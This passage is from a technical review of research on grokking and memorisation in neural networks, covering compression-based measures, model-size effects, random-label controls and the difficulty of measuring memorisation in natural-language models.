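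Capping the rank of that matrix from the start did not make the networks generalise sooner, even though the cap left more directions than the final solution needed. Capping the rank of the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising at all. This is good evidence that compression accompanies grokking in these networks but does not cause it.

### Model size and timing

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* shows that a network can generalise without first filling its memory. Some small transformers had more than enough capacity to memorise their training examples, yet their training and test accuracy rose together. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, link generalisation to a full memory.

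The paper explains this as a race between generalising and memorising. It compares how long a model takes to reach 99% test accuracy on modular division with how long the same model takes to memorise random labels containing as much information as the division training set. The smallest models learn neither task. Somewhat larger ones generalise before they would have had time to memorise. Even larger ones memorise faster than they generalise, so they fit the training set first and generalise later, which is grokking.

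Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the model's estimated capacity that the labels would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 · e^(11.1f).

For division modulo 113, the training labels contain about 43,000 bits, which would fill a model with 55,000 parameters. By this formula, a model twice that size takes about 3,100 epochs (passes through the training data) to memorise the labels, and one ten times that size takes about 37.

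Across ten datasets, the model size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in models about a third smaller than predicted. The fitted curves implied that no model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Some model sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

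Two networks can reach the same accuracy even if only one of them went through a phase of memorisation. A single measurement at the end of training doesn't show whether a network went through such a phase.

### What a fall in code length can show

A single compressed size doesn't show whether a network has memorised its data or learned a rule, unless that size is very small. A one-layer network like the one DeMoss and colleagues used has roughly 230,000 weights. If their method makes its bzip2 file 30 to 40 times smaller, the file still takes up around 200,000 bits. That is more than ten times the length of a plain list of the training answers, so the network could contain either the whole list or a rule for addition.

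A fall in the total description length is more informative than a single total. If the network still gets every training example right with a much shorter description, it has probably stopped storing some of them separately. This is the most likely explanation in the experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, because test accuracy rose as the description length fell.

But a fall at constant accuracy can have other causes. In the transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained, weight decay had shrunk the initial random weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. That shrinkage alone reduced the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later generalised. In a simpler network, effective rank also fell by about a tenth long after the network had learned to add. That fall depended on the optimizer's effective learning rate and disappeared when the rate was low enough.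 QuBD's estimate also kept falling after the validation loss had reached zero.

A control trained on random labels helps to rule out these causes. It should use the same architecture, training procedure, number of examples and measurement code. In the simpler network, effective rank fell by 10.5% when the network learned addition and by 1.1% when it memorised random labels. Similarly, after step 4,000, the effective rank of the feed-forward matrix fell by about 60% in the transformers that generalised and by 15–23% in those that memorised without generalising.

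The comparison can miss structure if training is poor. Basareh and colleagues tested lists in which some facts followed from others, such as pairs of siblings, where each fact implies its reverse. With carefully tuned training, these lists fitted into smaller models than random lists of the same length. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, all the lists needed models of the same size. Finding no gap between structured and random data is therefore weak evidence that a network could not exploit the structure.

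The way compressed size changes with the tolerance gives another clue to whether a network has memorised its data. Suppose a network stores 2,554 answers independently, and the loss is an average in nats. Guessing an answer at random gives a loss of 4.7 nats, so a tolerance of 1 lets the compressor drop about 21% of the answers and save 3,700 bits. A tolerance of 2 saves twice as much. If the network has a single rule instead, the compressor can't drop individual answers, and it saves bits mainly by making the weights less precise. Each doubling of the tolerance then saves a similar number of bits. DeMoss and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves of this kind to their final networks. In a real network, though, memorised answers share weights, so a memorising network could give a similar curve when the tolerance is small. Repeating the measurements on networks trained with random labels would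 show whether the curve's shape is a useful test.

The result also depends on whether the tolerance applies to the network's accuracy or to its outputs. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions a matrix in their simpler network needed. Preserving 99% of test accuracy took 110 directions before the network generalised and 65 after. Keeping the outputs within 10% took 122 both before and after. The accuracy-based count fell only because the network now scored right answers further above wrong ones, so larger errors no longer changed its choice. In the transformer, the output-based count did fall, from between 27 and 53 directions per matrix to between 8 and 13, which shows that the network had come to depend on fewer directions.

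### Why natural text is harder

Learned structure is easiest to separate from memorised data when the researcher knows the rule that generated the data. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses an artificial language with six-word strings and a vocabulary of 60 words. A string takes 35.44 bits to encode if every word is treated as equally likely, and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. Generalisation can therefore save at most 14.51 bits. If a network encodes a training string in 15 bits, the further 5.93 bits it saves must come from memory of that string.

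Nobody knows the corresponding limit for English. Shuffling the words doesn't provide one, because it destroys grammar, common phrases and facts all at once. A reference model gives a substitute, but the result depends on what the reference has learned. The same bits storing a fact in the trained model's weights count as unintended memorisation if the reference hasn't learned that fact, and as generalisation if it has.

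Another approach is to estimate how well a model would predict a passage if it hadn't been trained on it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained with and without a given example, which filters out common knowledge such as the fact that Paris is in France. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter threshold. It counts a passage as memorised only if the model predicts it better than a model could after learning as much as possible from the rest of the data, so being able to complete a phrase such as "Good morning" isn't enough. These comparisons need additional training runs, which take a lot of compute for large models, and they measure memorisation of individual passages rather than the total amount memorised in the weights.

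Facts have features of both learned structure and memorised data. No rule gives the year a particular club began, but knowing it is useful far beyond one training passage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) treats such facts as information that a model has to store, and reasoning skills as something better training can compress. Across 100 open models, newer ones did not recall detectably more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. This supports the distinction, but it means that much of what makes a language model useful would count as memorised data under a measure based on code length.

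An average loss can also hide memorised text. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) finds that the loss, averaged over many examples, is flatter along the weight directions used for memorisation than along those used for generalisation. Each memorised passage depends sharply on some direction, but the direction varies between passages. Removing the flat directions also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts.

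A measure of used capacity that checks only the average loss after compression can miss memorised data. Suppose a model stores 500 extra bits about each of 1,000 passages, in a dataset of a million passages with 64 tokens each. Discarding all 500,000 bits raises the average loss by only 0.008 bits per token. If the original loss is 3 bits per token and compression may raise it by up to 1%, a compressor can discard them all. To count these bits, the measurer has to test the loss on those 1,000 passages separately.
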